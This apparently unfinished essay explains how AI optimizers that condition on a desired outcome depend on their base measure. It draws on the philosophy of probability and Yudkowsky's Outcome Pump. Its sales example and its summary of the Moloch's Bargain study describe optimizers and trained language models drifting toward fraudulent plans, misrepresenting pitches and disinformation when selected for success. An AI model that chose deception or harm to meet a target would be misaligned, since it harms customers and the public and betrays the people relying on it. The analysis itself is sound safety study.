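# Which base measure should an outcome-conditioning AI optimizer use?

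## How conditioning on an outcome selects actions

Outcome conditioning is a way for an AI system to choose actions. The system starts with a probability distribution, called the base measure, over the actions it might take or the ways the future might go. It then samples from that distribution given that a desired outcome occurs. If asked for a correct proof, the system samples from what it would have written anyway, restricted to the cases that end in a correct proof.

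Researchers in several fields have arrived at this rule. In control theory and robotics it is called planning as inference. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) sets out a typical version, with a distribution over control sequences, a model that predicts where each sequence leads, and a distribution that marks the preferred states. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) starts with the simple case of an agent that must reach a particular state at a particular time, and infers the agent's path given that it arrives. Developers of language models mostly use a cruder procedure, in which they collect a model's attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds this procedure in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, among others, and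 summarizes it as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

Conditioning removes the futures in which the desired outcome doesn't occur and keeps the rest, including harmful ones, in their original proportions. The result therefore depends heavily on what the system would have done without conditioning. Two systems with the same goal and the same knowledge of the world can behave very differently if their base measures differ. Whoever builds such a system has to choose a base measure or inherit one from the training data.

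### The conditioning formula

Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, meaning how often the system would take a if nobody had asked for anything in particular. An action here can be a single move, a whole plan or a page of text, and the probabilities of all the available actions add up to 1. A world model supplies P(O | a), the probability that outcome O follows if the system takes a. The product of the two is the probability that the system takes a and O follows. Adding up these products over every action gives the probability of the outcome under the base measure:

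P(O) = sum over all a of P(a) × P(O | a)

The vertical bar stands for conditional probability. The usual definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives it, is a ratio: P(A | B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. With the action in the place of A and the outcome in the place of B, this becomes

P(a | O) = P(a) × P(O | a) / P(O)

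The denominator is the same for every action, so the probability of an action given the outcome is proportional to P(a) × P(O | a). An action can end up likely because its base probability P(a) is high or because it makes O likely, and a high value of one can offset a low value of the other. An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero, however likely it would make O.

The simplest way to sample from P(a | O) is rejection sampling, which draws an action from the base measure and its result from the world model, and repeats both draws until O happens. The action that led to O is an exact sample. This takes 1/P(O) draws on average, so rejection sampling alone is impractical for very ambitious outcomes.

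The world model predicts the results in this procedure, so its mistakes affect which plans pass the filter. A plan that the model wrongly rates as certain to succeed passes as easily as one that really is certain to succeed. Strictly, the system's base measure is over whole futures and combines P(a) with the world model.

### A sales example

Suppose a company asks an AI planner for a sales plan that reaches a hard quarterly target. Under the base measure, 999 plans in 1,000 are honest, and honest plans reach the target 2% of the time. The other 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, and fraudulent plans reach it 90% of the time.

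| Plan | Base probability | Probability of reaching the target | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.01998 | 95.7% |
| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.00090 | 4.3% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02088 | 100% |

Conditioning on success raises fraud from 0.1% of plans to about 4.3%, or roughly one plan in 23. If fraud were a hundred times rarer in the base measure, at 0.00001, with the same target and both success rates unchanged, its share after conditioning would be 0.000009 / 0.0200088, which is about 0.045%, or one plan in 2,200.

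A tester could easily miss the difference between these two planners before conditioning. If the tester reads 300 plans sampled from either planner's base measure, they will probably find no fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.001, the chance of finding none is 74%.

If the company carries out plans drawn from the conditioned distribution, it still reaches the target only 5.8% of the time, up from 2.1%. Honest plans are no more likely to succeed than before, so all of the improvement comes from choosing fraud more often.

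When actions have similar success rates, conditioning on success barely changes how often each is chosen. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the base measure picks each equally often. Conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better option to only 50.5%. The overall success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option. For one-step choices like this, Russo proves that the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. Russo concludes that the method is cautious, and that when exact conditioning fails, it does so by staying too close to the base measure.

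That is true of success as the system scores it. In the sales example, the relative gain is 177%, whether calculated directly or with Russo's formula. A company that cares about honesty would not call the result cautious. Russo does warn that a stand-in for the real success criterion can lead the system away from what its designers want.

### The ratio bound

There is a limit on how much conditioning can raise the probability of anything. Let B be any event at all, such as "the plan is fraudulent". The event "B and O" is a part of B, so it cannot be more probable than B. Therefore

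P(B | O) = P(B and O) / P(O) ≤ P(B) / P(O)

This proves that conditioning on O multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/P(O). In the sales example, 1/P(O) is about 48, so the probability of fraud can rise from 0.1% to at most 4.8%. An event B reaches this bound when "B and O" is as probable as B, which means that B always brings O about. Fraud in the example works nine times in ten, so its probability rises to 4.3%, nine-tenths of the bound.

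The bound is attractive for safety because it only requires B to be rare under the measure that the system actually samples from. Nobody has to know how B works or even have thought of it beforehand. But once P(O) is as small as P(B), the right-hand side reaches 1 and the bound rules out nothing. If the sales target is raised until honest plans reach it once in 100,000 tries and fraud reaches it half the time, P(O) falls to about 0.0005. Fraud then makes up 98% of the conditioned plans, even though its base rate is still one in 1,000.

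The bound is only an upper limit, and conditioning can also lower the probability of a harmful event B. Conditioning multiplies the probability of B by P(O | B)/P(O), which is below 1 whenever B makes success less likely than average.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran an experiment close to the sales example with real models. They had two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write pairs of sales pitches for electronics on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between the two pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama.

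Picking the better of two samples can at most double the base chance of getting one of kind B, because the winner is one of only two draws. Both models' increases in misrepresentation are well below that limit. They are also small in absolute terms. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen would go from about nine misrepresenting pitches to fifteen. Qwen had the larger increase in misrepresentation, but its win rate against its untrained self rose by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 6.26 for Llama. The sales task alone is therefore weak evidence that customers were rewarding false claims.

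In the same study's social media task, disinformation in Llama's posts fell after training, from 7.78% to 6.64%. In Qwen's posts it rose from 1.66% to 3.97%, a factor of 2.4, which is more than exact selection between two samples could produce. Training on winners gives only an approximation of the conditioned distribution, so a bound that holds for the exact distribution may not hold for the trained model.

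### Selection strength and KL divergence

Selection strength is the ceiling 1/P(O) expressed in bits, log2(1/P(O)). It measures how improbable the wanted outcome was under the base measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the same scale for optimisers in general. It takes the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one the optimiser achieved, and calculates log2 of the reciprocal. If one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the score is about 20 bits. The first sales planner has a selection strength of 5.6 bits.

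Each extra bit of optimization halves P(O), which doubles the upper bound on an event's probability given O. For an event with a base rate of one in 1,000, the bound reaches 1 at about 10 bits and no longer limits the event's probability.

A number of bits can only be interpreted relative to a base measure, since the same sales result could be 5 bits under one measure and 50 under another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such scales, assumes a "default distribution" over outcomes, which can represent beliefs about either what happens if nobody acts or what follows from some default action. These two distributions can differ greatly.

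The other standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q has moved from a distribution P:

D(Q ‖ P) = sum over all x of Q(x) × log( Q(x) / P(x) )

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times likelier x is under Q than under P, averaged over many draws of x from Q. The result is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

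Conditioning on O changes the probability of every future in which O happens from P(x) to P(x)/P(O), and the probability of every other future to zero. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 1/P(O) for every future that remains possible, so the average of the logarithm, which is the KL divergence from the base measure, is exactly log 1/P(O). *Lower tails via relative entropy* (Kozma and Samotij, 2021), a paper on random graphs, gives this proof in three lines. Selection strength and KL divergence are therefore equal when measured over whole futures.

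This is also the smallest divergence from P that any distribution can have if it makes O certain, so conditioning guarantees the outcome while changing P as little as possible by this measure. For any such distribution Q, D(Q ‖ P) equals log 1/P(O) plus the divergence of Q from the conditioned distribution, and that second term is never negative. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a database paper about scanned text, relies on this fact to justify keeping the original probabilities of the strings it retains. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make the same point about a language model whose wrong answers are filtered out by a checker. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, the filtered model's is the closest to the original.

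Conditioning is gentle only on average. In the sales example, the KL divergence over whole futures, meaning plans together with their results, is 5.6 bits. Over plans alone it is only 0.17 bits, because most of the change is in how lucky the honest plans are. (The two figures agree when the action determines the outcome, as when a checker evaluates a finished proof.) Yet fraud becomes 43 times more common. A small KL divergence can accompany a large change in the probability of a rare event, and rare events are usually what people worry about.

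### Hard conditioning and its relatives

Hard conditioning, the rule used so far, keeps the futures in which O happens, in their base proportions, and drops the rest. A quantilizer ranks actions by a score and samples from the top share q of the base measure, say the top 10%. Exponential reweighting multiplies each action's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward and a larger β makes the reweighting gentler. This favors high-reward actions without ruling any out. Kruszewski and colleagues show that with a pass-or-fail reward, exponential reweighting turns into hard conditioning as β shrinks to zero.

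*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses approximate rejection sampling to draw from an exponentially reweighted version of a pretrained model. Exact rejection sampling proposes each step of the output from the pretrained model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far its predicted reward falls below a fixed maximum. If high-reward steps are rare, it rejects nearly every proposal. The paper's method replaces the fixed maximum with a learned ceiling that depends on the output so far, which reduces the number of proposals but introduces a small, adjustable error. On a language model that writes by refining a noisy draft, the method matched the common practice of drawing several complete answers and keeping the best, with 20–40% fewer queries. It needs only samples from the pretrained model.

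### Candidates for the base measure

Everything above takes P(a) as given. The axioms of probability give no help in choosing it. They fix how probabilities combine and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, are silent about the initial assignment, apart from certainties and impossibilities. The main candidates are these:

- **Physical chance**: the tendency of a physical set-up to produce each result, whatever anyone believes about it, like the chance that a radium atom decays within a year.
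- **A predictor's credence**: the degree of belief that a reasoner, human or machine, has in each future given its evidence.
- **Human behaviour**: how often people would take each action in the same situation.
- **A uniform measure**: equal probability for every possible action, for example for every string of characters of a given length.
- **A simplicity-weighted prior**: more probability for actions that a short computer program can produce, typically half as much for each extra bit of program.

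## Chance, belief and the reference class, 1866 to 2007

Philosophers argued over several of these candidates long before anyone proposed an optimizer that would sample from one. Someone who says that one sales plan in 1,000 is fraudulent could mean a frequency in some group of plans, a physical tendency of whatever produces the plans, or somebody's degree of belief. On the usual view, all three obey the same axioms, so the ratio bound applies to each. But a bound on somebody's degree of belief that a plan will do harm does not by itself limit how often plans do harm.

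### The reference class problem

The probability of an event often depends on which group of cases one puts it in, its reference class. John Venn's *Logic of Chance* (1866) introduces the problem with an imaginary man, John Smith, and invented statistics. In these, 99 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 19 in 20 paupers of that age and only one in three consumptives (people with tuberculosis). A man can belong to all three groups at once, which leaves it unclear how likely he is to survive the year.

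Venn first considers the mild case, where each class contains the next. Smith is an animal, a man, an Englishman and perhaps a Suffolk farmer. Venn supposes that 99 animals in 100 die within a year, so a class that wide gives a useless estimate of Smith's chances. A very narrow class contains too few people for stable statistics. Venn advises choosing the narrowest class the data allow, because "the more special the statistics the better", provided there are enough of them.

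This advice fails when two classes merely overlap. Suppose that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira and that nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Neither class is narrower than the other, and the two statistics don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go. If 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives go, and 50 people belong to both groups, those 50 could all be among the 100 English people who come to no harm, or all among the 100 consumptives who get no benefit. Both statistics therefore hold whether all 50 recover or all 50 die.

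Venn denies that this is a contradiction, because he thinks a probability describes a long series of cases and never an individual. He says we can conclude "nothing whatever" about John Smith in particular. An insurance office could use either table and be right in the long run, he adds, but only until the consumptives noticed that they would pay less by declaring their illness. They would then change the mix of customers on which the office had calculated its rates. A base measure fitted to human sales plans has a similar weakness, since salespeople may start copying the planner and customers may learn to distrust its pitches.

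Hans Reichenbach, a later frequentist, defended the view that every probability refers to a class, even when ordinary speech hides it. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he points out that nobody can check a single-case probability. If someone gives a die a 5/6 chance of landing above one, a single throw can't refute them or show that 3/4 would have been a worse estimate. A doctor who calls a patient's death from tuberculosis highly probable must therefore mean the frequency of death in similar cases. Even the claim that Napoleon was probably ill at the battle of Leipzig refers to a class, in this case reports from the kind of chronicle that usually turns out to be accurate. The class could as easily have been Napoleon's battles, which shows how much freedom there is in choosing one.

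Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, describes a version of it as still widely accepted. For overlapping classes such as Venn's, Reichenbach saw no formal solution and recommended collecting data on the people who belong to both. Thorn disagrees and argues that one can often make a reasonable estimate for the overlap from the two classes' frequencies alone. In the Madeira case, though, those frequencies are compatible with any frequency from 0 to 100% in the overlap, so any specific estimate requires an extra assumption.

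The sales planner has the same problem. Suppose that one plan in ten comes from a firm close to bankruptcy, that 0.91% of those plans are fraudulent, and that 0.01% of other firms' plans are. Over all firms the rate is still one in 1,000. With the success rates used earlier, 2% for honest plans and 90% for fraud, conditioning on success gives these results:

| Reference class | Fraud before conditioning | Fraud after conditioning |
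|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.10% | 4.3% |
| Firms close to bankruptcy | 0.91% | 29% |
| Other firms | 0.01% | 0.45% |

The ratio bound holds in every row. It is no help to a struggling firm that has to decide which row describes it.

A planner that serves thousands of firms is in a somewhat better position. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making many individual predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistical tools still can't solve it for one individual. If two models give clearly different probabilities to many of the same firms, the results at those firms will show that at least one model is wrong, whereas a single firm's result provides almost no check.

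### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that versions of every main interpretation of probability have the reference class problem, which philosophers had usually treated as a difficulty for frequentists. On the classical account, associated with Laplace, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favorable, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. Logical probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence. A propensity depends on how one describes the physical set-up. Credences have the problem too, if a reasoner is supposed to base them on something like frequencies.

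Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem. A radical subjectivist, for example, accepts any credences that obey the probability axioms, so no choice of reference class can be a mistake. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should let the resulting numbers guide their actions.

Hájek then separates a metaphysical question from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is how probable Smith's survival is. Hájek answers that Smith has no unconditional probability of survival, only a probability given that he is a consumptive, another given that he is a pauper, and so on. He concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion, rather than being defined as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. The epistemological question is which of these conditional probabilities someone should use, and Hájek concedes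 that this question remains.

A separate argument for the change is that the ratio has no value when the condition has probability zero. If we choose a point on the Earth's surface at random, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, yet given that it does, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely a half. The same problem arises for an optimizer if its target is a temperature of exactly 20 degrees. That outcome has probability zero under any smooth distribution, so 1/P(O) has no value and rejection sampling never finishes. Making conditional probability basic would give P(a | O) a meaning in this case, but we would lose the ratio bound.

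David Lewis keeps the ratio definition in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) and allows infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Every possibility then gets some credence, so the ratio always has a value. Examples like the equator therefore don't commit anyone who accepts infinitesimals to Hájek's conclusion.

Hájek's remedy removes the appearance of contradiction, but Venn had already done that in 1866 by saying that Smith has two different averages. The remedy doesn't help an insurer who wants to quote a premium. A subjectivist can answer the epistemological question better than Hájek's concession suggests, by conditioning on everything they know. Someone with credences over all the possibilities has exactly one number for Smith's survival given their total evidence, so they don't need to choose a reference class.

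That reply is correct but incomplete, because it makes everything depend on the person's initial credences. If they decide what counts as relevant evidence before they have those credences, their reasoning is circular, because relevance is itself a matter of probability. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, draws this parallel between the reference class problem and the older problem of total evidence. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a related point about medicine, that reinterpreting a patient's probability as a credence instead of a propensity leaves open which facts should constrain the credence.

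A working AI system is in the subjectivist's position because its program draws from one definite distribution, given everything in its input. Its base measure is therefore a matter of fact. The reference class problem returns when someone asks whether that distribution is safe. Testers measure a rate of harm over one set of inputs, but the next real input belongs to many sets, and the rate may differ between them.

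### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. It works well for cards and dice, where nearly everyone agrees on what the possibilities are.

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that it can fail badly in other cases. He considered a circle of radius 1 and an equilateral triangle inside it, with its corners on the circle. He asked for the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle, and he gave three different answers.

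1. Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
2. Choose a direction, then choose the chord's distance from the center at random between 0 and 1. The chord is longer than a side if that distance is below 1/2. The probability is 1/2.
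3. Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method is uniform over a different variable. An optimizer that conditioned on a long chord would have a selection strength of about 1.6 bits under the first measure, 1 bit under the second and 2 bits under the third. Under the ratio bound, conditioning could multiply the probability of an unwanted event by up to 3, 2 or 4 respectively.

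The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's question has a definite answer. The question doesn't mention the circle's exact size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if someone shifts or rescales the circle slightly. Only the second method passes this test, and Jaynes reported that straws tossed onto a circle from a height agreed with it. This is a good answer for straws, but it depends on the problem's symmetries, and it is hard to think of a comparable symmetry for business plans.

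The difficulty also arises with plans, where no geometry is involved. If a planner applies a uniform measure to a menu of plans, whoever wrote the menu has in effect chosen the base measure. A menu with two entries, "honest" and "fraudulent", gives fraud a probability of 50%, while a menu with nineteen honest campaigns and one fraudulent one gives it 5%. With the usual success rates, conditioning on the sales target raises these probabilities to 98% and 70%.

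Reichenbach objected to the principle of indifference for a different reason. Even if everyone agreed that some cases were equally possible, only observation could establish that they occur equally often, and once there are observed frequencies, nobody needs the principle. An optimizer's designer can answer part of this objection by making a program choose uniformly from a list, but they still have to decide what goes on the list.

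### Propensities and Humphreys's paradox

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that some probabilities are physical tendencies, or propensities. One of his arguments concerns a very long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, mixed with a few throws of a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still about 1/4, but the probability of a six on any of the fair throws is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that the probability of a six depends on the conditions that produce the throw, not on the series the throw belongs to.

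This seems to give a single event its own probability, but it doesn't entirely get rid of the reference class, since one still has to say which conditions make up the set-up. When Lewis calls a coin fair, he is using shorthand for a fact about the coin, the tosser, the air and the landing surface together.

Propensities seem to run from causes to effects, and that leads to a more serious difficulty. Paul Humphreys set it out in *Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities* (1985). A source emits a photon toward a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others, with nothing in advance determining which. Let I be the event that the photon reaches the mirror, and T the later event that it passes through. Humphreys makes four assumptions about the propensities at the time of emission. With simple numbers put in, they are:

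1. The photon may or may not reach the mirror: P(I) = 0.5.
2. If it reaches the mirror, it may pass through: P(T | I) = 0.5.
3. If it doesn't reach the mirror, it can't pass through: P(T | not I) = 0.
4. What happens at the mirror has no influence on whether the photon got there: P(I | T) = P(I | not T) = P(I) = 0.5.

The first three give P(T) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Bayes' theorem then gives

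P(I | T) = P(I) × P(T | I) / P(T) = 0.25 / 0.25 = 1

which is also common sense, since a photon that passed through the mirror must have reached it. But the fourth assumption gives 0.5. Humphreys kept the fourth assumption and concluded that propensities don't obey the probability calculus. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* (2004), says that the photon was meant to represent any system with conditional propensities strictly between 0 and 1, so details about mirrors won't remove the problem.

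Many replies reject the fourth assumption. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, argues that each set-up has its own probability function, which obeys the ordinary calculus, and that conditional probabilities are ratios within it. For a throw of a die, the propensity for a two given an even number is the propensity for a two divided by the propensity for an even number, and nobody thinks that the evenness causes the two. Similarly, P(I | T) = 1 describes what the whole photon set-up tends to produce, so it doesn't require transmission to act on the past.

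*The propensity theory* (2007) restates propensities using Judea Pearl's account of causation and offers this as a solution to Humphreys's problem and the reference class problem. Pearl distinguishes between observing that something happens and intervening to make it happen. In the photon example, if an experimenter observes a photon behind the mirror, it certainly reached the mirror. If the experimenter puts a photon there by hand, the probability that the source's photon reached the mirror stays at 0.5. On this reading, the fourth assumption is true of interventions and Bayes' theorem is about observations, so they don't conflict.

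Mauricio Suárez, in *Propensities and pragmatism*, instead gives up the claim that propensities are probabilities. On his view, a propensity is a disposition that shows itself in probabilities, much as a coin's bias shows itself in its chance of heads. Humphreys complains that the various replies answer different versions of the paradox. *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996) also separates the question of what an inverse propensity means from the question of whether dispositions are consistent with theorems such as Bayes'.

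Schwarz's reply seems sufficient for the probability calculus, but it means that a conditional propensity no longer always measures how strongly one thing tends to bring about another. Someone who found propensities attractive because they were causal may be disappointed.

### Why outcome conditioning needs an inverse probability

An optimizer that conditions on an outcome uses P(a | O), the probability of an earlier action given a later result. Humphreys's paradox is about this kind of probability. If the fourth assumption held for it, P(a | O) would equal P(a), so conditioning on success would change nothing. The sales planner would choose fraud one time in 1,000, however hard the target was.

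Humphreys's paradox is no objection to building an outcome-conditioning optimizer, because every draw in rejection sampling runs from cause to effect, first the plan and then its result. The inverse probability of a kind of plan is its share of the plans the sampler keeps, which fits Schwarz's reading.

It does count against one way of describing the system. The planner and its sampler together form a new physical set-up with a propensity of about 4.3% to choose fraud. The outside world hasn't changed, however, so a designer can condition the choice of plan but not the chance events that affect how the plan turns out.

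### Credence and the Principal Principle

Lewis thought of probability mainly as credence, and held that people who do so should also believe in chance. He used a short questionnaire about a coin toss at noon to examine how credence and chance are connected.

If you are sure that a coin's chance of falling heads is 50%, your credence (degree of belief) in heads should also be 50%. It should stay at 50% if you learn that the coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses but remain sure that the chance this time is 50%, because past tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance. Now suppose the coin was tossed at noon and a reliable witness later tells you that it fell heads. Your credence should then be close to 100%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%.

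Lewis's Principal Principle covers all these cases. Let C be a reasonable person's initial credences, before any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. Then

C(A | X and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence in the chances. Lewis gives no exact definition, but he suggests that facts about history up to time t generally qualify, as do facts about how chances depend on history. The witness's report doesn't qualify.

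Lewis's last question is about someone who is unsure of a coin's chance of heads, with credence 27% that it is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62%. This example shows how the two kinds of base measure differ for an optimizer. If the person conditions on heads, their credence that the chance is 80% rises from 51% to about 66%. Conditioning a credence on success shifts beliefs about how the world works toward hypotheses that make success likely. A planner that carried those beliefs into its next decision would be too optimistic about its coin. If it had started from the coin's actual chance, it would have had no hypotheses about the coin to reweight.

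Lewis also derives a second version of the principle, in which the chances at a given time are the credences any reasonable person would have if they knew the complete history up to that time and the complete theory of how chances depend on history. Any gap between a predictor's credences and the chances therefore comes from missing information or unreasonable starting beliefs.

The gap can be very large for software. Programs usually "choose at random" by running a deterministic calculation on a starting number, the seed. Once the machine has its seed, the complete history determines which plan the program will draw if the machine works properly, so the chance of fraud on that draw is practically 0 or 1. The figure of one in 1,000 is the credence of someone who doesn't know the seed, or a frequency over many seeds. A designer who put the chance into the ratio bound would learn nothing. Meacham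 (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, criticizes Lewis's theory on related grounds, because it is incompatible with the probabilities of statistical mechanics, which physicists use even where they take the underlying motion to be deterministic.

Lewis requires a reasonable believer to give every possibility some credence, because someone who gives a possibility zero credence can never learn that it is true. But an optimizer's designer would like to give certain actions zero probability, because conditioning can't raise it. Credences that are reasonable for predicting what people do will include some credence for the terrible things they might do, so a designer who uses the same credences as a base measure for acting gives those terrible actions some probability too.

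### Is a known future outcome admissible evidence?

Lewis's rule that credence should match chance normally doesn't apply when the evidence includes information about how the chance process turned out, which is the standard example of inadmissible evidence. Schwarz's *Can evidence be inadmissible?* gives the simplest reason for this restriction. If the evidence includes the fact that A is false, credence in A must be zero, whatever the chance of A was.

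Information about a future chance can also be inadmissible. Lewis describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tosses a coin at every turning, and has a 42% chance of reaching the center by noon. By 11:30 the chance has fallen to 26%. If they had known this at 11:00, they would have known that their first half hour would go badly, so the information is inadmissible at 11:00. Learning past chances causes no such problem. Peter Vranas imagines a crystal ball that reveals the chance of the event you care about, along with the chances of past events, and points out that you should ignore the past chances.

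In the sales example, let A be "the planner draws a fraudulent plan" and let E be "the firm reaches its target". Suppose the chance of A before the draw is 0.1%. Someone who learned E from the future should have 4.3% credence in A, not 0.1%, so E is inadmissible.

They can still use Lewis's second version of the principle, under which credences given the complete history and theory of chance equal the chances. Conditioning both on E keeps them equal, so credence in A should match the conditional chance of A given E, which is P(A and E) / P(E). That is the outcome-conditioning formula with chance as the base measure. Meacham notes that philosophers disagree about what counts as admissible, and a later paper, Meacham (2010), examines mistakes others have made about the role of admissibility. The argument here requires only that history and the theory of chance be admissible, and that E have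 a chance above zero.

But an optimizer usually hasn't learned that the outcome will occur. It supposes the outcome in order to choose a plan, then has to drop that supposition. Once the sales planner has conditioned on success and is about to act, the company's credence in reaching the target should be 5.8%. It should be 100% only if the company has news from the future or a machine that discards every future in which the target isn't met. The Outcome Pump, a time-resetting device in a 2007 thought experiment, is such a machine, and its readers have disagreed about whether it samples from physical chances or from somebody's beliefs.

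## The Outcome Pump and what it samples from, 2007 and after

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a pocket device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to require heads and then flip a coin, you will see heads. In the story, physicists say that any future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so the user isn't killing earlier versions of themselves. The pump has no mind, and it can't break the laws of physics. In effect, it does rejection sampling with the real world in place of a world model.

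### The reset function

The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. In Yudkowsky's example, the pump resets 99% of the time if a coin lands heads and 1% of the time if it lands tails, which turns even odds into odds of 99 to 1 in favor of tails. If r(x) is the reset probability for outcome x, the general rule is

P(x | no reset) = P(x) × (1 − r(x)) / P(no reset)

This is the conditioning formula with "no reset" as the wanted outcome. The pump keeps 1% of the heads and 99% of the tails, which is half of all flips, so its selection strength is 1 bit. The probability of tails rises from 50% to 99%, just short of the doubling that the ratio bound allows.

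Yudkowsky's second example is a machine that spits out money. The pump resets with probability 99.999999% after a $10 payout and 99.99999% after a $100 payout. It therefore keeps one $10 payout in 100 million and one $100 payout in 10 million, so it favors the larger payout by a factor of only ten. If the machine normally pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user will still get $10 about 99% of the time.

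But a broken pump doesn't reset anything, so every future in which it breaks remains. If those are the only two payouts and the pump breaks once in a million uses, the pump is broken in at least 91% of the remaining futures. Yudkowsky's story includes this limit. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the time machine fails before the outcome occurs.

### The mother in the burning building

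The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump can't process English, but it has scanners. The user holds up a photograph to identify the mother's body and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the building.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of almost 1. This is meant to exclude outcomes that upset the user, but it equally favors outcomes in which the user can't reach the button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it.

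Suppose the user forbids explosions, and the mother instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one way of getting her out of the building and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody can list all the ways in advance. The user also cares about things they never thought to mention, such as whether she is burned or traumatized, or whether the family dog dies fetching help. A human rescuer wouldn't consider blowing up the building, so the request sounds safer than it is. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that the only safe genie is one that already shares all the user's standards of judgment.

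In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, which people had been citing as proof that Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. Yudkowsky denies this and points out that the central example isn't an AI. The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of them. That complexity affects how much information a designer has to put into an AI's goals, which is a separate question from what the AI could work out about people.

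### The base-rate objection

Some later readers think the essay's conclusion is wrong because it ignores base rates. People get out of burning buildings, with or without help, far more often than explosions throw them clear. A device that only filters futures should therefore produce a rescue, unless the user makes a wish that a rescue can't satisfy. On this view, only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. The objectors draw on quantilizers, which were proposed after 2007 and limit how far an agent can depart from a base measure.

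Yudkowsky says that the pump isn't sentient, so it can't be looking for loopholes. This weakens one defense of the essay, that it concerns a hostile genie, although the essay opens with a wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes that a malicious genie couldn't exploit. If the pump is as dangerous as such a genie, the danger has to come from the filtering.

The outcome depends heavily on when the pump measures the distance, which the essay doesn't specify. To be 100 meters away within 5 seconds, the mother would have to average 72 kilometers an hour, faster than any rescuer could carry her. In twenty minutes, an ambulance could take her much farther than an explosion would.

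A reset probability below 100% provides another safeguard. If the pump never resets successes and resets failures 99.9% of the time, it keeps at least one future in 1,000. By the ratio bound, it can't make any event more than 1,000 times likelier, even if success is almost impossible. At 99.9999%, the limit is a million. But if the wish is sufficiently unlikely, the pump will usually do nothing, leaving the mother in the building.

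### Whose probabilities does the pump use?

The base-rate objection applies only if the pump samples from something like an onlooker's credences. The reply is that a machine which reruns the physical world samples from physical chance instead.

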